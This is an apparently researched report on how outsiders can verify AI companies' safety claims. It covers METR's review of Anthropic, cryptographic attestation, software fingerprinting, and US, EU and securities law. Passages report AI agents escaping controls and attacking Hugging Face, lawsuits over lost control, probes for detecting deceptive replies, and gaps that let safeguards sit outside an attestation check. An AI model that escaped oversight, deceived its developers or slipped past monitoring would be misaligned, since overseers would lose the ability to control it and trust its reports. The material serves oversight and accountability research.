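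Seth and Sankarapu propose letting outside evaluators examine the model's internal workings. In one set of experiments they cite, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare, in which case most alarms would be false. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest replies, and only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not mature enough to suffice on their own, and they propose a pilot within existing voluntary arrangements.

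They also concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with more moderate consequences. Tests can establish that a model has an ability, or that its bias or errors stay within certain limits under specified conditions. Many claims about safeguards are of this kind, such as the claim that a classifier blocks a certain class of requests.

Testing from outside can't settle claims such as "no other customer is exempt" or "nobody switched the classifier off last month", because a tester could get identical replies whether they were true or false. An auditor can settle them with logs and configuration records, without having to interpret the inside of a neural network, because they concern the company's systems and staff. For most announced measures, access to ordinary business records would therefore help more than access to the model's weights.

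### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the most extensive inside review of an AI company's claim so far, METR examined the speed of research at Anthropic. This matters for safeguards because Anthropic's scaling policy ties a set of precautions to that speed. METR worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI doing research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

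Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it received:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- historical data on the efficiency of training and on the computing power used
- headcounts, and records of which staff had contributed to progress
- counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys, analyses and documents about research done by AI
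- about 15 interviews with important staff

Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases and excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews. Two of its researchers met METR frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR considered them the company's best-informed people on the subject. Their help made the review possible, but it also meant that METR depended on the company to assemble much of the evidence.

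METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

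Inside access changed the result. Infobae reports that METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's published document for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the Mythos model brought a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

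#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose how much access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on redacted material.

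Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider cannot tell which one applies to a given passage.

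Anthropic's redactions have already made one dispute impossible to settle in public. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run. Ord argues that such an increase usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that allowing for it would reduce the acceleration in the test scores to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, rather than on the test scores. Ord's objection weakens the published evidence. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously, but readers can't check this.

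A company can protect sensitive details without asking readers to take so much on trust. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR was able to state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of an audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second independent reviewer could also read the unredacted report and publish only whether its conclusions follow from the evidence.

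#### The August risk report

METR also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In its 20 October review of the section on misalignment, METR questioned the company's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, the same day as the assessment of acceleration.

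For the second review, METR read the public report, a private version and other confidential data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For example, the public report gave the speed-up as "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, Rodriguez writes.

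The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.1. A doubling of the rate was one of the conditions in Anthropic's policy, and readers had no way to know that the company's own estimate was so close to it. With uncertainty as wide as METR reported, an estimate of 1.97 can't establish whether the true figure was above or below 2. An auditor who finds "less than" or "up to" in a safety claim should therefore ask for the number and its margin of error.

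This was the second time METR had found fault with this part of a Risk Report. In its review of the February edition, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. These objections concerned the evidence and did not mean that the conclusion was false.

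The November assessment had some features of AAL-2 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues, because METR saw far more confidential data than usual and did its own analysis. But it covered one question at one company, and Anthropic controlled both the data METR received and the text the public could read. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although the companies give it free access to their models. It has reasons to stay on good terms with them, but it published a finding two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut that was awkward for the company.

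Confidential access also makes an auditor a target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public AI models, and that attackers had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can reasonably ask how well an auditor protects confidential data before sharing, for example, the settings of a classifier for biological weapons.

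### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software processed a request. It lets an outsider check a running server without seeing its contents or trusting its operator's description. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip designed so that even the server's owner can't read or alter it.

Suppose an AI company wants to prove that a particular classifier checks its customers' requests.

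1. An auditor examines the server software, including the classifier and its cut-off. The auditor then publishes a fingerprint of the approved version, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from the files. Changing the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 would produce a completely different fingerprint.
2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates the fingerprint of the software that it loads and keeps it where that software can't change it.
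3. The customer's program sends the server a random number. The server has to include this number in its answer, so it can't reuse an old one.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
5. The customer's program uses the manufacturer's public certificate to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and compares the fingerprint with the auditor's.
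6. If they match, the program encrypts the request so that only the protected environment can read it. This stops the operator from showing the customer one server and sending the request to another.

Apple has used a similar arrangement since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It publishes fingerprints of the server software in a public log, and the phone sends requests only to servers that can prove they are running a logged version. Apple built this to protect customers' privacy, but the same technique could be used to verify safeguards against misuse.

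A successful check proves that a genuine chip loaded exactly the software with that fingerprint, but not that the software works well. A classifier that blocks nothing also has a fingerprint and would pass the same check.

The check also covers only what goes into the fingerprint. If the server loads the cut-off from a separate file after startup, the company can change the cut-off without affecting the result. The same applies to the list of exempt customers and to routing rules on another machine. Exemptions may change every day, so including the list would mean a new fingerprint every day. The auditor could instead approve software that accepts a new exemption only with two signatures and records each exemption in a log that nobody can edit.

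Customers can check only their own requests. An auditor would need to know about every machine that runs the model to establish that no unprotected copy exists. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly consider a deployed model difficult to monitor because the monitors have to know about all of its use. They suggest keeping the weights in one highly secure data centre and watching it closely.

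They also see trusted execution environments as a way to confirm that the company deployed the same model that evaluators tested. That would address a weakness in Anthropic's evidence for Claude Opus 4, some of which came from tests of an earlier classifier. If the evaluators had published the fingerprint of the version they attacked, anyone could have seen that the deployed version was different.

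In 2024 the computing company Phala measured a slowdown of under 7% for most language-model requests on Nvidia's H100 chips in protected mode, and almost none for the largest models. The engineering is probably a bigger burden than the slowdown, because the company has to put every relevant setting inside the fingerprint, have each version approved and replace servers that can't produce the evidence. Urgent repairs would take longer if an auditor had to approve them first, so the rules would need to let the company make emergency repairs immediately and have them reviewed afterwards.

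The protection also depends on how well the chip resists tampering, and Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced government. An AI company that rents its servers may have little opportunity to tamper with them, but one that owns its data centres physically controls the hardware meant to verify its claims. Scher and Thiergart stressed that inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and they expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify many kinds of claims.

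### Software fingerprints in cars and slot machines

Regulators in two other industries already identify approved software in the products they oversee, but they do it differently.

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021, a carmaker needs an approved system for managing software updates before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. An authority or its technical service assesses the system, and the certificate lasts up to three years. The carmaker must record the software versions in every vehicle system covered by an approval, along with data for checking that nobody has altered the software. Before each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything covered by the approval, such as the brakes. If it does, the carmaker may need the authority to extend the approval or issue a new one.

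Software that matters for a car's approval can carry an identification number, the RXSWIN, which the carmaker assigns. An inspector can read this number through the car's diagnostic port to learn which approved version the car should contain, but relies on the carmaker's records and protections for assurance that the code matches that version.

Gaming regulators check the code more directly. A laboratory tests a slot machine's software, and the regulator approves that exact version and keeps its digital fingerprint. Inspectors can later visit a casino, calculate the fingerprint of the software in a machine and compare the two. If even one character of the program has changed, the fingerprints won't match.

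| | Cars | Slot machines | A possible version for AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | The update process and the vehicle type | Each version of the critical software | The update process, and each major version of a classifier |
| What an inspector checks | An identification number, backed by the maker's records | A fingerprint of the installed code | An attested fingerprint of the running code |
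| Small updates | Allowed without new approval if they don't affect approved features | Usually need approval if they touch critical software | Allowed within limits, with a record of every change |
| Main weakness | Relies on the maker's processes | Slow, and needs inspectors on site | Settings or servers outside the fingerprint |

The car model suits AI companies better because they adjust classifiers too often for a laboratory to test each version. But a label the company assigns itself would add little to its announcement. A workable combination would let the company make small changes within agreed limits, such as a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7, with attestation to prove that the running software enforces those limits.

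Gaming regulators also have a numerical standard to test against, which cryptography cannot supply. Nevada requires a slot machine to pay back at least 75% of the money wagered, on average, and a laboratory can calculate the expected payback from the program. Machines with the same fingerprint run the same code, so the laboratory's result applies to all of them. AI safeguards have no generally accepted standard like this. A fingerprint could prove that the classifier now running is the one that resisted 50 hours of attacks by outside experts, but someone would still have to decide whether 50 hours is enough.

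Fingerprints also require outsiders to rely more on the people who do the checking. In the 1990s, a programmer at Nevada's gaming regulator used his inside knowledge to rig slot machines. An auditor who approves AI safeguards would need controls, including a second person to sign each approval and a public log of the fingerprints, so that nobody could quietly replace one.

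## Laws that penalise false safety claims

Companies can't opt out of the law the way they can refuse an audit or decline to build attestation into their servers. Since January 2026, California has regulated what the largest AI developers publish about their most serious risks, and New York has passed a similar law. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under much older laws against misleading consumers. Companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now does, are also liable to investors for false statements.

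### Three sets of AI safety rules

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act was originally a different kind of law, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

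The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

California's SB 53 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) and the New York amendments (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) share most of their wording. The EU relies more on confidential reports to its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

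| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company publish its framework? | Yes | Yes | The AI Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary only where the risks make one necessary |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Can it be fined for a false statement about compliance? | Yes, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable | Same as SB 53 | Yes, if it misleads the Commission in reply to a request for information |
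| Must it report a change to a deployed control? | No, only a material change to the framework, within 30 days | Same, but the state can add reporting duties | Yes, to the AI Office, if the change seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

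The two state laws contain two separate civil bans on false statements. The first ban prohibits a large developer from misleading people about whether it follows its framework. The second ban prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and is broad enough to cover a launch announcement, a system card or a spokesperson's reply to a journalist.

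The good-faith exception applies to statements, but not to the duty to follow the framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could defend a statement that it had complied if it sincerely and reasonably believed that its framework didn't require safeguards against misalignment for that model. But if a court read the framework as the critics do, that belief would not excuse OpenAI's failure to comply.

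Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition clearly covers a claim about a classifier for biological weapons, but almost certainly not one about alerts to teenagers' parents.

#### When a company changes a control

SB 53 would not normally require a company to tell anyone if it raised the cut-off of its biology classifier from 0.7 to 0.9, a change that doubled the number of harmful requests that got through in the earlier worked example. The company must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model, but the classifier is separate software, and the company's own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. If the company instead made a material change to its written policy, it would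 have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The company could still break the law if it promised a particular level of protection in its framework, because the new cut-off might breach its duty to follow that framework. It could also break the law by continuing to describe the old level in public, since that description could become misleading. A tester should therefore note which details a company has put in its framework, because only those become legal duties.

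New York could close some of this gap without a new statute, because the office that will run the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements, such as confidential notice of major changes to controls. In the EU, a signatory would probably have to update its report to the AI Office if it switched off the biology classifier, but probably not if it made a small adjustment to the cut-off, and the public might not learn of either change.

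A regulator also has to find out about a violation. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Engineers who can see the live settings are much more likely than outsiders to notice that an announced control isn't running.

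### How large the fines are

Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million with the size of the companies in spring 2026, when OpenAI was worth $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. The fine would have been about 0.005% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with the same revenue would be $600 million.

California legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's amendments cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

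A maximum fine of $1 million is a weak deterrent to false claims. If regulators caught one false statement in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, so the fine alone would deter only lies worth less than that to the company. However, the statutes don't specify how to count violations, and a regulator could argue that ten misleading system cards are ten violations. An official finding that a company had lied about its safeguards could also cost it far more in lost customers and lawsuits than the fine.

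### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law and which is thinner than its scaling policy. The Midas Project objects that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. According to Gallagher, the legally binding framework is vague, and the scaling policy, which contains the detailed promises, has no legal force.

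When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said that its scaling policy would remain voluntary and would reflect what it considered best practice, even where that differed from legal requirements. This explains why a company might want two documents, but it doesn't address the complaint that the binding one contains so little. SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks, since they can be fined for breaking an ambitious promise but not for leaving it out.

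The criticism is strong when applied to the duty to follow a framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its scaling policy, it could argue that it had still followed the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid, because it covers what a company says in any document about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could drop a voluntary classifier without breaking SB 53, but it could not lawfully claim that the classifier was still running.

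California could also argue that the scaling policy is itself a framework under SB 53, which defines a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. New York's amendments use the same definition. The scaling policy seems to fit it whatever Anthropic calls the policy, though no court has considered the point.

#### Whether the law should set standards

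Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, sees SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to determine the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. A law passed in 2023 might, for example, have required companies to keep running filters that attackers had learned to evade by 2025.

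Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she objects to companies writing their own. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. She also thinks audits would achieve little without better standards, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied.

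Two California laws signed in September 2026 create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for organisations that check AI systems. The laws don't require companies to be audited, but an audit can help reduce a company's liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Under the original timetable, auditors must register from 2029, but Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered the state to move some deadlines forward by about a year.

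Ball's argument is a good reason not to specify a classifier's design or cut-off in a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to give notice of changes. A legislature doesn't need to know the best setting for a classifier to require a company to report, in confidence if necessary, that it has switched the classifier off.

### Safety claims as advertising

Consumer protection laws apply to safety claims about any product, so they cover many claims that SB 53 doesn't. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, and many states follow a similar approach. Regulators generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company also needs reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it.

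In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on ordinary text. Outside tests of a chatbot's safeguards could provide similar evidence against a company's safety claim, if the claim is specific enough to test. Courts often dismiss vague phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as empty praise.

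Literally true claims can also be deceptive if they create a false overall impression. If a company announced, "Our classifiers block requests about biological weapons," but ran them on only one of its three products, customers of the other two might have grounds to sue.

#### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence. Several also object to how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT for children under 13, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

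Eight US states suing OpenAI allege that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports. They want fines and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards, TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports.

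OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, conceded that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls and break reminders. Arab News notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media's tests lend some support to the states' position, though OpenAI disputes the tests of parental alerts.

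The suits mostly concern whether ChatGPT was as safe as OpenAI implied, not whether its announced controls were running. OpenAI could lose even if every control worked as described, because the product might still have been more dangerous than its marketing suggested. It could also win without proving that any particular classifier was switched on. Internal records that the states might obtain during the litigation would therefore reveal more about deployed controls than a verdict would.

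Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). A hundred violations at that rate would match the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. ChatGPT has far more than a hundred users in Florida, so the total could be much higher if each user counted as a separate violation.

### What regulators have done about mismatches

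No regulator appears to have publicly accused a company of breaking SB 53 by departing from its framework. When the Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had done so with GPT-5.3-Codex, California's justice department told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, the public doesn't know whether the state investigated and rejected the claim, is still investigating it or never opened a case.

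The closest case is California's suit of 16 November 2026, which followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that they had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

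Bonta is relying on older law to challenge this alleged mismatch between announced and actual safeguards. His suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for endangering the community. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to change the company's practices and make it give up profits from them. Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53.

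SB 53's reporting duty may not cover the Hugging Face attack. A loss of control counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either from the attack. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In August OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

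OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It has published a technical report and an independent report, and it denies obstructing the investigation. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

Discovery in the suit, in which each side has to hand over relevant records, could answer some of these questions. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that this might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may see much less if the parties settle before trial. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, and the FTC has begun investigating the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

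### Safeguards in a securities filing

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement that describes its business and risks. If the registration statement contains a materially false or misleading statement, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and the company can't use good faith as a defence.

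Investors' claims can be much larger than the fines in AI safety laws. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $50 and states in its filing that classifiers protect all its products. Investors then learn that its largest product never had a classifier, and the shares fall to $40 as a result. The buyers could claim up to $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. SB 53 doesn't let members of the public sue a company for misstating its safeguards.

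Anthropic relied on a forecast about future models when it told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Congress gave companies some legal protection for forecasts, but not in initial public offerings. Even so, a forecast is an opinion, so under a 2015 Supreme Court decision an investor would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it or made it misleading by leaving out facts.

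Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate this claim, because it was admitting to a danger. Securities law encourages companies to disclose bad news, since investors can hardly complain about a risk the company warned them of. That makes an admission in a filing fairly credible. Descriptions of safeguards need more scrutiny, especially true but vague wording like the "less than a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August Risk Report. In a filing, such a phrase could be misleading if the difference mattered to investors.

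Once a company's shares are trading, fraud law also covers misleading statements outside its filings, including blog posts and system cards that investors rely on. For these statements, investors have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. But American securities law doesn't require a company to announce every change to its operations, and loosening one classifier may not matter to investors even if it endangers other people.

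The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against the software company SolarWinds shows how a regulator might pursue a company over false claims about its safeguards. The SEC sued in 2023, after Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software to enter government networks. SolarWinds had described its password rules and access controls on its website, and the SEC alleged that staff knew the company wasn't following them. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim about the website go ahead. The SEC dropped the suit in November 2025, before any court had decided whether the published controls matched the real ones.

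## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

Courts and regulators have settled very few disputes about AI safeguards, so customers, journalists and researchers usually have to judge companies' claims themselves. They have to combine documents, test results and sometimes internal company records, which may conflict. They can then give each claim one of four verdicts.

### The four verdicts

| Verdict | When to give it | Minimum evidence |
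|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The control runs as claimed, on the products and for the users named | A test or record that doesn't depend on the company's word and covers every product in the claim, plus a baseline if the company says the control is new |
| Partly confirmed | Part of the claim meets that standard | The same evidence for that part, and a statement of what remains open |
| Not verifiable with the access available | The evidence within reach would look much the same whether the claim were true or false | The reason for this, and the test or record that would settle the claim |
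| Contradicted | The claim was false for the period it covered | A conflicting company record or statement, or repeated failures that the claim rules out, once the tester has excluded innocent explanations |

Each claim in an announcement should get its own verdict. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it named ten main controls, six of which left nothing for an outsider to see. A verdict of "partly confirmed" for the whole announcement might have been fair, but readers would not have known whether the confirmed part was the biology classifier or the rewards for people who found ways around it.

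Each verdict should also include its date, because controls can change quickly, and a description of what the evaluator had access to. A customer may be unable to verify a claim about the security of the model's weights that an auditor with the access logs could quickly confirm.

"Not verifiable" applies when a test was inconclusive or when no outsider could observe the control. It doesn't imply that the company is hiding something. If a tester could check a claim with an ordinary account but hasn't tried, the claim has no verdict yet.

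The verdict "contradicted" needs the most care because it means the company told the public something false. One dangerous answer contradicts a claim that a classifier blocks all dangerous requests, but not a claim that the classifier is running, since no classifier catches everything. The date of the evidence also matters. OpenAI switched on its eating-disorder alerts only in September, so a missing alert in August would contradict a claim that they ran from launch day, but not a claim that they run now.

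### When seeing nothing is evidence

Testers often find no sign of an announced change. That is evidence against the change only to the extent that they would have seen it if it had happened. In March 2022, after Russia had announced a nuclear alert, the lack of movement at its bases was good evidence that the status of its missiles had not changed, but almost no evidence about its command system.

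Suppose a tester checks 1,000 announcements, and the company changed the control in 700 of them. The chance of a real change before any test is therefore 70%. In the other 300 cases, the tester correctly finds no change 95% of the time, which is 285 cases, and wrongly finds one in the remaining 15.

If the tester misses half of all real changes, they also see nothing in 350 of the 700 cases where there was a real change. Real changes then make up 350 of the 635 cases with no sign of a change, or 55%. If the tester misses only one real change in ten, real changes make up 70 of 355 such cases, or about 20%.

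| Chance that a real change goes unseen | When this might apply | Estimate after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Testing the security of the weights through a chatbot | 70% |
| 50% | Too few prompts, or only some of them on the right subject | 55% |
| 20% | Enough prompts for the usual 80% chance of detection | 33% |
| 10% | A larger test aimed at the right product and subject | 20% |

In the first row, the tester learns nothing. The tester would learn only slightly more from a test with as many prompts as the Reuters one on Grok. Such a test would miss a real fall from 82% to 67% about 60% of the time, so finding no clear difference would lower a 70% estimate that the safeguards changed only to about 60%.

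More prompts don't help if they are on the wrong subject, such as nuclear weapons when the classifier covers only biological ones. Repeating a test doesn't help either if it misses the same changes each time. If two tests each miss half of all real changes, for unrelated reasons, and neither finds a change, the estimate falls to 39%. If both miss the same changes for the same reason, the second test leaves the estimate at about 55%.

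Before relying on a test that found no change, a tester can estimate the chance that it missed one. For a simple count of refusals, the tester can calculate this chance with the formula for sample size. For a new kind of classifier, the tester can try the same prompts on a rival product known to have a similar control. If that product blocks almost none of them, the prompts are probably too mild to reveal the control.

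The starting figure of 70% is a judgement, and readers will differ. It might be higher for a dated promise in customers' contracts and lower for a vague line in a blog post. If a test that misses one change in ten finds no change, a reader who started at 90% should end at about 49%, and one who started at 30% should end at about 4%. A tester can serve both readers by publishing the strength of the evidence separately. Here, the test is 9.5 times as likely to find no change if the company changed nothing as it is if the company made a change (0.95 / 0.10).

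Even an estimated 20% chance that the company made the change doesn't justify "contradicted", because one in five companies judged that way would have told the truth. A single test that finds no change can lower the estimate from 70% to 5% only if it misses no more than about 2% of real changes. Few outside tests are that sensitive, so evidence of a contradiction will more often come from a company's own records and statements.

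Positive signs carry more weight. In the same example, even the test that misses half of all changes raises the estimate to 96% when it detects one. The tester still has to rule out other causes, such as a new underlying model.

### What published scorecards measure

People who can't run their own tests may turn to scorecards that grade AI companies on safety. A prominent one is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's summer edition came out in July.

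The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports, benchmark scores and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey, and stopped collecting on 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

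Tests of running models provide only four of the 37 indicators, all in an area called Current Harms. If the experts had weighted that area's nine indicators equally, those four would have determined about 7% of the overall grade (4/9 of the area's 1/6 share).

The benchmark scores also didn't reflect a serious failure at xAI. Its Grok 4.3 tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the four benchmarks and did better on the fourth, yet the experts gave xAI an F for Current Harms and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to undress others, including minors, in pictures. None of the four benchmarks appears to test for this kind of misuse.

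Most of the other indicators rest on what companies publish or tell the Future of Life Institute, which acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. That assumption is reasonable for comparing policies, but not for checking whether an announced control is running. For example, the institute notes that xAI has released some of its system prompts. Someone checking the controls would also need to know that the public copy had been missing the text xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

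The experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. When they assessed whistleblower protection at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred, because staff without a safe way to complain might stay silent even if their employer had mistreated someone.

A change in a company's grade is also weak evidence that its safeguards changed. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. The institute had also added two indicators to that edition, on safety incidents and military use. A grade may also be based mainly on a different product from the one in the announcement. The institute assessed Anthropic mainly on Claude Opus 4.7, not on Fable 5, which the company released in June.

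#### Grades for safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used no evidence of how deployed systems behaved. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

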